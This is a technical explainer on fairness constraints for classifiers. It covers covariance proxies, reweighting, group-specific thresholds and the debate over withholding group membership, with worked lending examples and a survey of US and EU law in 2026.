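This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerns average scores. Good applicants average 0.75 in group A and 0.54 in group B, so the scores are still unbalanced. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's theorem, because approvals are still more reliable in group A, which violates predictive parity. The lender meets one condition with its scores and the other with its decisions, while each theorem concerns two conflicting conditions on the same output.

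The same distinction explains why Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded on COMPAS where Pleiss and colleagues failed. Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gap in the error rates of a high-risk label at a cut-off of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated.

Their procedure first finds the equal error rates that cost the decision maker least. It then looks for the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates, moving some people to different scores at random. They also tested a version that equalises only true positive rates, using American survey data on who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They imagined a lender that approves people with scores above about 0.9, and compared people educated beyond secondary school with everyone else:

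| | Reliable payers approved, more educated | Reliable payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, Reich and Vijaykumar's method | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalising the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Requiring calibration as well added nothing to the loss and barely affected the accuracy of the scores.

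The method works only if the decision maker has a reason to follow the scores. In each group, the repayment rate must be at least the lender's threshold among approved applicants and below it among rejected applicants. The original lender meets this condition for thresholds between about 0.18 and 0.67. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 0.86, and the lender would lose money on group B's approved applicants, who score 0.667. To keep equalised odds at that threshold, the lender would need a true positive rate at least 24 times its false positive rate, compared with 8 times now.

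## How fairness constraints are built into training

Zafar and colleagues build the fairness condition into training, so that the algorithm searches for the boundary with the lowest loss among those that meet the condition. The main difficulty is stating the condition in a form that a training algorithm can use. Pleiss and colleagues, and Reich and Vijaykumar, instead change a classifier's scores after training.

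### Why training cannot use error rates directly

A learning algorithm changes a classifier's weights in small steps, using the slope of the loss to find changes that reduce it. An error rate has no slope that could guide these steps, because it stays flat until an applicant's score crosses the cutoff and then jumps. Suppose the lender scores applicants by income minus twice the debt minus 15, and rejects anyone below zero, including 80 of the 400 good applicants in group B. Raising the weight on debt from 2 to 2.001 changes every score a little, but if no score crosses zero, the false negative rate stays at exactly 20%. If one more good applicant falls below zero, the rate jumps to 20.25%.

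The condition is also non-convex. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value. Approving everyone gives both groups a false negative rate of zero, and rejecting everyone gives both a rate of 100%, so either policy satisfies equality of opportunity. But a cut-off halfway between the two might reject 20% of good applicants in one group and 50% in the other. The acceptable cut-offs therefore have gaps between them, and an algorithm can settle on one without reaching a better one across a gap.

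### Decision boundary covariance

Zafar and colleagues first solved this problem for disparate impact, in work they released in 2015 and published in 2017. They replaced the gap in selection rates with the covariance between group membership z and signed distance from the boundary:

covariance ≈ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)

N is the number of people in the training data, and z̄ is the average of z. Training then minimises the loss while keeping the covariance in the range from −c to c, where the developer chooses c. A smaller c forces the groups closer together but usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

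With z = 1 for group A and z = 0 for group B, the covariance equals the difference between the groups' average distances, times the fraction of people in A, times the fraction in B. If the groups are the same size and the average is 4 in A and −2 in B, the covariance is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Setting c to 0.5 would limit the difference in averages to 2.

This measure changes smoothly as the boundary moves. For a linear classifier it is also a linear function of the weights, so a convex problem stays convex when the constraint is added. Zafar and colleagues apply the constraint to logistic regression and to support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin on either side. At the solution, neither loss nor covariance can be improved without making the other worse. Training requires each person's group, but the finished classifier doesn't, so it can avoid disparate treatment.

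A developer can add a separate constraint for each protected feature. Separate constraints on race and gender could still leave Black women worse off, so Zafar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for each combination.

The formulas use the raw score, without dividing it by the constant that would turn it into a true distance. Halving every weight therefore halves the covariance without changing any decisions. The loss discourages shrinking the weights this way because it also depends on the size of the scores, but a classifier can still meet a limit above zero partly by shrinking its scores.

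### Minimising unfairness within an allowed loss

American disparate-impact doctrine lets an employer defend a disparity as a business necessity. As Zafar and colleagues describe it, the employer must then show that its practice causes the least disparity possible given the performance it needs. They swap the objective and the constraint in training to fit this defence. The algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and records its loss. Among the boundaries whose loss is at most 1 + γ times as large, it then finds the one with the smallest absolute covariance. With γ = 0.05, for instance, the employer accepts a loss up to 5% higher.

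Zafar and colleagues write that γ = 0 gives the most fairness possible with no loss of accuracy. But logistic regression usually has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, and in that case γ = 0 returns the original classifier. The constraint also limits the training loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same.

Another version limits the loss for each person. Suppose the original classifier gives a good applicant an 80% chance of repaying. In logistic regression, the loss for that applicant is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If the lender allows the loss to double, the new probability can't fall below 0.8², or 64%, so a lender with a cut-off of 50% still approves the applicant. Such limits can protect people from losing an approval, but they also restrict how far training can reduce the covariance.

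Zafar and colleagues did not extend the reversed problem to error rates, because standard solvers could not handle the non-convex objective it would produce.

### Extending the measure to errors

To measure errors, Zafar and colleagues code the true outcome y as 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. The product y × d(x) is then positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. They define

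g = min(0, y × d(x))

which is zero for every correct prediction. For a wrong prediction, it is minus the person's distance from the boundary. The two applicants from the start of the report had scores of 5 and −3:

| Score | Decision | True outcome | y × score | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Approved | Would repay | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Approved | Would default | −5 | −5 |
| −3 | Rejected | Would repay | −3 | −3 |
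| −3 | Rejected | Would default | 3 | 0 |

For equal accuracy, the constraint limits the covariance between z and g across everyone. For equal false positive rates, g counts only mistakes about people who would default, and for equal false negative rates, it counts only mistakes about people who would repay. Equalised odds requires the last two constraints together.

Unlike the earlier covariance, this one isn't convex. Zafar and colleagues split the sum by group:

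−(N₁/N) × Σ g over group 0 + (N₀/N) × Σ g over group 1

N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the two groups. Dividing this by N gives the covariance, which must lie between −c and c. The papers call g convex, but for a linear boundary it is concave, since the smaller of two linear functions bends downward. The error doesn't affect the method, because only one group's sum has a minus sign in front of it, so one part is convex and the other concave either way.

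A problem with this structure is called a convex-concave program. The solver starts with a trial boundary and replaces the concave part of each constraint with a straight-line approximation. It solves the resulting convex problem and repeats the process from the new boundary until the solution settles. For example, in one of the two constraints, the approximation treats everyone in group 1 who is currently classified correctly as if they would remain so. Because the approximation is never looser than the original constraint, any boundary that meets it also meets the original.

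This procedure can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zafar and colleagues therefore can't guarantee the best trade-off between loss and covariance, although they could for disparate impact. They also warn that the covariance may be inaccurate when there is little training data.

They found no tractable version for false discovery or false omission rates. The false positive rate is an average over people who would default, and that group stays the same when the boundary moves. The false discovery rate is an average over approved applicants, so moving the boundary changes both the number of mistakes and the number of people in the denominator.

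### Equal covariance with unequal errors

The covariance depends on how far wrong predictions are from the boundary as well as how many there are. Suppose two groups have ten people each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2, each at distance 1 | 1, at distance 2 |
| Sum of g | −2 | −2 |
| Average of g | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% |

The covariance is exactly zero, but the classifier is wrong twice as often about group A. In general, the average of g is minus the error rate times the average distance of the misclassified points from the boundary. Zero covariance means that this product is the same in both groups, so the error rates are equal only if the misclassified points in each group are, on average, about equally far from the boundary.

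Zafar and colleagues call zero covariance a proxy because it doesn't guarantee equal rates. They also say that equal rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough training set, but this isn't true in general. If each group has one error in ten, at distance 1 in group A and distance 5 in group B, the error rates are equal but the covariance is 0.1. More data with the same pattern wouldn't change this. A strict limit on the covariance can therefore rule out a classifier that meets the criterion exactly.

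### The 2019 correction

In 2019, Zafar and colleagues reported a mistake in their 2017 constraint for false positive rates. It averaged g over everyone in the training data instead of only the people whose true outcome is negative. People who would repay added nothing to the sum but still counted in the denominator.

The original lender in the running example approves 10% of would-be defaulters in each group. If all of these mistakes are at distance 1, the two versions give different answers:

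| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Of these, approved | 100 | 160 |
| Average of g over everyone (2017) | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Average of g over would-be defaulters (2019) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The 2017 version gives a difference between the groups even though their false positive rates are equal. The difference would have been zero if the lender had approved 160 defaulters in each group, which is 16% of the defaulters in group A and 10% of those in group B. The two versions agree only when base rates are equal.

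The 2017 constraint for false negative rates has the same flaw. A lender that rejected 200 good applicants in each group would have satisfied it, even though those were 20% of the good applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B.

The mistake may have affected the 2017 paper's test on COMPAS, where 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If errors were equally far from the boundary in both groups, zero covariance would have allowed a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants. With the constraint, the rate was still 6 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Zafar and colleagues attributed the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people, but the faulty average may also have contributed.

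### How badly the proxies can miss

A proxy is useful if a small proxy value means the real gap is also small. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that this is often not the case. They focus on demographic parity and the original covariance, which they call a linear relaxation because it uses the full value of each score instead of only its sign.

One weakness of this covariance is that it doesn't depend on the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every score. Raising the intercept raises both groups' average scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. If three applicants in group A score 4, 1 and −5, and three in group B score 2, −1 and −1, both groups average zero.

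| Change to every score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 1 of 3 | None | 0 |
| Add 1.5 | 2 of 3 | All | 0 |

The constraint can't distinguish between these three lenders, although the last one favours the opposite group from the first.

Flexible models make the problem worse. Suppose group B has 100 applicants and an average score 3 points below group A's. Raising the scores of ten already approved applicants by 30 points each would close that gap without changing any decision. A simple linear model can rarely change a few people's scores that much without changing many others, but a flexible model can do so more easily. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible model on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset and found that tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in selection rates unless they also forced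 the model to be simpler.

They also criticise the convex-concave relaxation, which they find closer to the true gap but still far from it. Their evidence for this is thinner, because it comes from a two-dimensional toy dataset and they apply the relaxation to demographic parity, although Zafar and colleagues designed it for error rates. On real data, they test only the linear version.

SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, trains with a relaxed fairness measure but checks the real gap between groups. It adds the relaxed measure to the loss with a weight λ. The classifier might favour group A at λ = 0 and group B at λ = 1. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously in between, so it must be zero for some value of λ. SearchFair finds that value by repeatedly halving the range of λ. After ten halvings, the range is about a thousandth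 of its original width.

In tests on six datasets, SearchFair brought the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates close to zero, and only one other method matched it. Its fairness guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved equal selection rates did so by making almost the same prediction for everyone. Lohaus and colleagues don't cover equal accuracy across groups.

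### Reweighting the mistakes

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones, which avoids the need for a proxy for the fairness condition. Each round first sets a penalty for violating each constraint, which rises while the violation persists. It then trains a classifier on data where some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others, according to the current penalties.

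The original lender misclassifies 15% of group A and 12% of group B. For equal accuracy, suppose the penalty on the difference in error rates is λ. If the groups are the same size, each mistake about group A has a weight of 1 + 2λ, and each mistake about group B has a weight of 1 − 2λ. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so a mistake about group A counts one and a half times as much as one about group B. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do the retraining without any information about the fairness criterion.

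At λ = 0.5, mistakes about group B don't affect the objective, and above that they improve it. This can happen if the features reveal group membership and the model already predicts as well as it can for both groups. Reweighting then can't make the model more accurate for group A, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make it less accurate for group B.

The procedure stops when changing either the penalty weights or the classifier would bring almost no further gain. It outputs a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant. Randomising allows better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but two identical applicants may get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a search over a grid of penalty weights that returns a single classifier. This search is practical for two groups, but equalised odds with four groups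 would require a six-dimensional grid.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error rate is close to the lowest that any mixture could achieve under the constraints. How nearly it meets the constraints depends on three things:

- A cap on the total price. With a cap of 100, this adds about 1 percentage point to the possible violation.
- How early the procedure stops. The worst-case number of rounds grows with the square of the cap.
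- Sampling error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people behind each rate. For false negative rates in the running example, this term is about 1.6 times as large for group B's 400 good applicants as for group A's 1,000.

The proof assumes that each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their results. In these tests, which covered demographic parity and equalised odds, the method generally matched or beat earlier ones. It can also handle equal accuracy, but not calibration or predictive parity, because those measures divide by the number of people who receive a given prediction, and that number changes with the classifier. Zafar and colleagues faced the same obstacle. Agarwal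 and colleagues released their code as an open-source package called Fairlearn.

### An algorithm for false discovery rates

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, solve the denominator problem by comparing each group with a fixed range instead of with the other group. Suppose the false discovery rate must be at most 20% in every group. This means that

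wrong approvals ≤ 0.2 × all approvals

Both sides of the constraint are sums over people, so it is linear. In the running example, group A has 100 wrong approvals, which is within its limit of 180, but group B has 160, which is over its limit of 96. The lender could comply by approving 300 good applicants and 75 bad ones in group B.

Since nobody knows the best range in advance, the algorithm tries many and keeps the most accurate result. If the lower group's rate should be at least 80% of the higher group's, with a slack of 10 percentage points, eight ranges are enough, the second of which runs from 10% to 25%. A slack of 1 point takes 80 ranges. Each additional criterion multiplies the number of ranges, so two criteria with a slack of 1 point would take thousands.

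Celis and colleagues prove that, for each range, the best classifier under a linear constraint adds a correction to the person's probability of a positive outcome minus 0.5, and predicts positive if the total is above zero. For equal selection rates, group B's correction is a constant times the probability that the person belongs to B, divided by B's share of the population. If the constant is 0.05 and half of the population is in B, a loan applicant who certainly belongs to B is approved if their repayment probability is above 40%. The threshold is 45% for someone equally likely to belong to either group. The classifier can therefore favour a group without using recorded group membership, by inferring membership from other features. The algorithm can find the best constants because they are the solution to a convex problem.

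These results assume that the developer knows the true joint distribution of features, groups and outcomes. In practice, the developer estimates it from a sample, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. If the estimated and true distributions differ by 5 percentage points in total variation, meaning that the probability of any event can be off by that much, the classifier's error rate may be up to 10 points above the benchmark. With many features, even an estimate that close could require more data than most lenders have.

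### Smooth approximations to a yes-or-no decision

Other researchers keep Zafar and colleagues' approach but use a more accurate proxy. An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, however far the applicant is from the boundary, so the proxy should level off at 0 and 1. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a hyperbolic tangent, which is zero for rejected applicants and rises towards 1 for approved ones. A steeper curve is more accurate, but its slope is less useful to the training algorithm.

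*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses similar S-shaped curves as hard constraints. One is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the score. An applicant who scores 0.1 gets a value of 0.52, barely above the midpoint. If the developer multiplies scores by 50 first, the same applicant gets 0.99.

The same idea would fix the earlier example with ten people in each group. The steep curve would give each mistake a value of almost exactly 1, whether at distance 1 or distance 2, so the constraint would count two mistakes in group A and one in group B.

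Khatti and colleagues state that if every applicant's value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values differ by at most ε, then the groups' actual selection rates differ by at most ε + γ. This bound is slightly too low. Suppose half of group A has a value of 0.8 and the rest 0, while a quarter of group B has a value of 1 and the rest 0.2. Both averages are 0.4, so ε is 0. Since γ is 0.2, the stated bound is 20 points, but the selection rates are 50% and 25%. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 25 points in this case. The difference hardly matters when γ is small. The covariance has no comparable bound because scores have no upper limit.

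Their experiments support using steep curves. On Adult and on a dataset of law students, models trained with the ordinary sigmoid fell well short of the ratio of selection rates that the constraint required. Models trained with scores multiplied by 50 matched it closely. Constraining the covariance could also reduce the disparity, but there was no simple way to tell which value of c would produce a given ratio.

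Because the steep curve is nearly flat away from the boundary and isn't convex, training can again stop short of the best solution. Khatti and colleagues report no trouble from this on their two datasets. They focus on selection rates and say the method extends readily to criteria based on errors, but meeting one kind of constraint doesn't ensure that a model meets the other. On the Adult dataset, a model that met an 80% limit on the ratio of selection rates was 76% accurate for men and 92% accurate for women.

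All of these methods apply the constraint to the training data, so they depend on its quality. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 approaches to fair classification and introduced errors into the training data. Methods that build fairness into training or alter the data beforehand often missed their fairness targets. Methods that adjust a finished classifier's predictions were less affected by the errors, but gave less control over the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

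## Group-specific thresholds and the dispute over withholding group membership

Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts a trained classifier's decisions without retraining the classifier. It changes how scores turn into decisions, using only each person's score and group. To set it up, a lender needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes, but not the features behind the scores.

### Finding error rates that every group can reach

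The lender starts by plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The resulting ROC curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is above all the scores and nobody is approved, to the top-right corner, where it is below all of them and everyone is approved. The curve comes closer to the top-left corner the better the score separates good applicants from bad ones.

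The lender can also reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. Equalised odds requires a single point that every group can reach, so the lender picks the most profitable point on the upper-left edge of the area that lies under every curve. If the curves cross there, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Otherwise, at least one group needs two thresholds. The lender rejects people below the lower one, approves people above the upper one and decides at random in between.

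Equality of opportunity requires only that the true positive rates match. Each group can therefore stay on its own ROC curve, even if the false positive rates differ. If scores take many values, the lender can find a threshold in each group that gives the chosen true positive rate, so it doesn't have to randomise.

The earlier score with values 0.9 and 0.1 shows the difference. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the lender wants as few mistakes as possible:

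| | No adjustment | Equality of opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved, A and B | 90%, 56% | 56%, 56% | 58%, 58% |
| Bad applicants approved, A and B | 10%, 1.6% | 6.3%, 1.6% | 6.5%, 6.5% |
| Accuracy, A and B | 90%, 90% | 75%, 90% | 76%, 86% |
| Total mistakes | 400 | 700 | 751 |

To achieve equality of opportunity, the lender approves a random 62.5% of the people in group A who score 0.9 and keeps its decisions for group B unchanged. It has to randomise only because the score has two values. To satisfy equalised odds, it approves 65% of the high scorers in group A, all of those in group B, and a random 5% of group B's low scorers. After either adjustment, the lender's decisions are no longer equally accurate for the two groups.

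The two criteria differ more when defaults are expensive. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender can still keep 70% of its original profit under equality of opportunity. Under equalised odds, every policy that approves anyone loses money, so the lender does best by rejecting everyone.

### The credit-score case

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them don't default, so a default costs it about 4.6 times what it earns from a borrower who doesn't default.

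| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equality of opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender about a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

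Equalised odds cost the lender more than equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Equality of opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters, whereas equalised odds requires it to classify every group as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict. Non-defaulters in all groups therefore find it slightly harder to get a loan under equalised odds.

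The profits were calculated from a model rather than taken from a real lender. Hardt and colleagues point out that a score at which 18% of people default on some account corresponds to a default rate of only about 2% on a new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly.

### When adjustment after training fails

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is each person's true probability of repaying, given their features and group, no other method can satisfy equalised odds at a lower expected loss. If the score is only close to the true probability, the expected loss is close to the minimum. Suppose that, among people with the same group and outcome, the share scoring above any threshold is within 1 percentage point of what the true probabilities would give. The expected loss is then at most about 2.8 points above the minimum.

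But a very accurate classifier can still be a poor starting point. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues prove this in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) with an example that has one feature besides group membership. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 95% of one group and 5% of the other would repay. In both groups, a credit check correctly classifies 90% of the applicants who would repay and 90% of those who would not.

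Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only to avoid mistakes approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Its decisions don't distinguish between people within a group, so an adjustment that uses only those decisions and group membership must give everyone in a group the same chance of approval. Equalised odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups. The lender therefore approves applicants at random and is wrong half the time. Ignoring membership and following the credit check would have satisfied equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

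The adjustment would have worked if it had started from probabilities. In the first group, applicants who pass the check have a 99% chance of repaying and those who fail have a 68% chance. In the second group, the figures are 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second reproduce the credit check exactly.

Woodworth and colleagues accept this, but reply that limited data is generally not enough to learn the true probabilities. They also show that adjustment can fail even for a model that estimates probabilities, if the model is too simple to use both features. They recommend training with a constraint that allows small differences between groups, then applying Hardt and colleagues' adjustment to fresh data to reduce the remaining differences. Finding the best classifier this way is generally computationally intractable, so they propose a weaker version of equalised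 odds that is easier to train for.

### Keeping membership out of the decision

Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. This makes them a form of disparate treatment.

Zafar and colleagues give this as a main reason for building the criterion into training. Their constraint uses group membership only during training, so the finished classifier also works where a lender can't find out who belongs to which group. In return, they accept some loss of accuracy, about 5% in their tests on synthetic data.

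Whether group-specific thresholds add unequal treatment or remove it can depend on what information the score uses. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial history with their group membership. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups. The same group-specific shift produces equalised odds in both. In the first, the shift cancels the score's use of membership, while in the second it makes decisions depend on membership when the score did not. The score, group and outcome can have the same joint distribution in both situations, so an auditor who has only those three can't tell which one applies.

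### The objection from Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that withholding group membership from the decision achieves less than it seems to. Other features often reveal something about a person's group, and a constrained classifier can satisfy its constraint only by relying on those features.

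If the features completely reveal group membership, a flexible enough classifier can infer each person's group and apply any group-specific rule. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat this more leniently than open use of membership. They add that developers would have an incentive to collect features that predict group membership but not the outcome.

If the features only partly reveal group membership, the classifier favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. This changes how people rank within each group. A woman whose features are more typical of men can lose a job she would otherwise have got, while a man whose features are more typical of women can gain one.

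Lipton and colleagues also prove that this reduces accuracy. Their theorem concerns limits on the difference or ratio between groups' selection rates, and assumes that the lender knows everyone's true probability p of repaying. Approving a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2p − 1. For any fixed number of approvals in each group, the lender therefore maximizes expected accuracy by approving the people in that group with the highest p, which means using one threshold per group.

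Suppose the lender must approve one more person in group B. Approving an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying adds 0.1 expected mistakes, while approving one with a 30% chance adds 0.4. A constrained classifier may still choose the second applicant if their other features are more typical of group B. At the same selection rates, the constrained classifier cannot be more accurate than group-specific thresholds, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

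Lipton and colleagues say that their results don't directly apply to equality of opportunity. But Hardt and colleagues prove that for any criterion that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions, a lender that knows the true probabilities can find the best possible rule using just those probabilities and group membership. Both equality of opportunity and equal accuracy are criteria of this kind.

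### Hair length, admissions and five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues tested the objection with Zafar and colleagues' constraint on selection rates. They first invented a hiring dataset of 2,000 people in which past employers had considered only work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. (In the paper's formulas, the more experienced group has the longer hair, which seems to be a misprint.) The constrained classifier nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

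An employer could prevent this by leaving hair length out, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that few would knowingly include it. Their second, more realistic test used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at an American university, where admission rates for men and women were within 1% of each other. The researchers changed some admitted women's labels to rejections to imitate past discrimination. The other features, such as country and interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

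Of the 43 students who lost their places because of the constraint, five were women. The constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6% and could not raise it further. Group-specific thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could raise it to about 100% with a drop in accuracy of less than one point.

The third test used five public datasets, with people grouped by gender or marital status. The table gives the ratio of selection rates, where 100% means the groups' rates are equal. Lipton and colleagues set the thresholds to match the accuracy of the constrained classifier.

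| What the classifier predicts | No constraint | Constraint | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

These gaps probably overstate the loss from withholding membership, because they also include the failures of one particular method. On the credit card data, the constraint lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and made the ratio slightly worse. A lender that withholds membership could avoid that result by using the unconstrained classifier, which did better on both measures. Lohaus and colleagues later showed that constraining this covariance can leave a classifier far from meeting the intended fairness criterion. The theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments, but it doesn't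 estimate how large the loss will be.

### When group-specific thresholds aren't available

The best reply to Lipton and colleagues is that many decision makers can't use group-specific thresholds. An American lender isn't allowed to ask about race or gender for most personal loans, and where it is allowed to ask, some applicants refuse to answer. For such a lender, the relevant comparison is between a constrained classifier and others that don't use group membership.

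In that comparison, reordering people within groups is often unavoidable. If the lender wants to narrow the gap in selection rates without using group membership, it has to favor features more common in the disadvantaged group. The best classifiers that Celis and colleagues derive also do this. A lender that finds this unacceptable can remove features with little bearing on repayment, or accept a larger gap.

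This reply has a limit, because applying the constraint also requires the group membership of people in the training data. The constraint suits a lender that has this information about past borrowers or volunteers but lacks it for new applicants. A lender with no such records can't use either method without guessing group membership.

An organisation may also hold records in which each person's group has been randomly scrambled to protect privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* covers this case.

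The method in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) first trains a predictor that doesn't use the scrambled records, then estimates its error rates for the true groups. It then applies a modified version of Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, because the ordinary version would not guarantee equalised odds for those groups. The final decision still depends partly on the scrambled record, so the method protects privacy but doesn't keep group information out of the decision.

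Constrained training also has a legal defence. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that such training resembles designing a fair test in advance, which fits the ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* better than changing the results afterwards. Everyone faces the same rule, even though its designer considered the effect on each group. But this defence fails if the classifier relies on a feature deliberately chosen as a proxy for race.

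### The law in late 2026

American law restricts open use of group membership most clearly in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out Hardt and colleagues' method for those tests. Title VII also explicitly bans disparate impact, so only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove that ban, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains. In lending, the April 2026 rule took effect on July 21, according to the CFPB. It rejects disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* sets out.

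Some regulators and lenders now argue that avoiding disparate impact forces companies to commit disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission gave this as a reason for dropping disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If courts agree, constrained training could also be at risk, because the developer uses group membership to choose the rule.

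The EU's AI Act addresses a different obstacle, the limits that data protection law places on using sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging this second set of organisations to look for bias. All of them must meet six conditions:

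- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
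- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The amendments are in force, although many duties for high-risk systems now start only in 2027 or 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Article 4a mentions neither training constraints nor group-specific thresholds. Its deletion rule is easier to follow with constrained training, because a developer can delete the group records after training and testing, whereas a lender with group-specific thresholds needs to know every new applicant's group.

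## Experiments on what equal error rates cost

Equalising error rates usually adds mistakes, and the number depends on how the groups differ. Zafar and colleagues started with synthetic data so they could choose those differences. Each dataset had 10,000 people described by two features, with 2,500 people in each combination of group and true outcome. Both groups therefore had a base rate of 50%, which removes the conflicts between criteria that unequal base rates cause.

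### Gaps in opposite directions

In one dataset, an ordinary logistic regression that didn't use group membership was 78% accurate. It predicted positive outcomes too rarely for the first group and too often for the second. The first group had a false positive rate of 14% and a false negative rate of 31%, compared with 30% and 12% for the second. These differences largely offset each other, so the classifier was about equally accurate for both groups, at 78% and 79%.

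Constraining false positive rates alone shrank both gaps to 1 percentage point and lowered accuracy to 75%. Constraining false negative rates, or both rates, gave the same result.

This happens because the second group is a copy of the first, moved up three units on the second feature. A linear classifier will score the two groups differently if it gives that feature any weight, so it can equalise either error rate only by ignoring the feature. Ignoring it equalises the other rate too. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an error rate of about 25% in both groups, which matches the 75% accuracy in the experiment.

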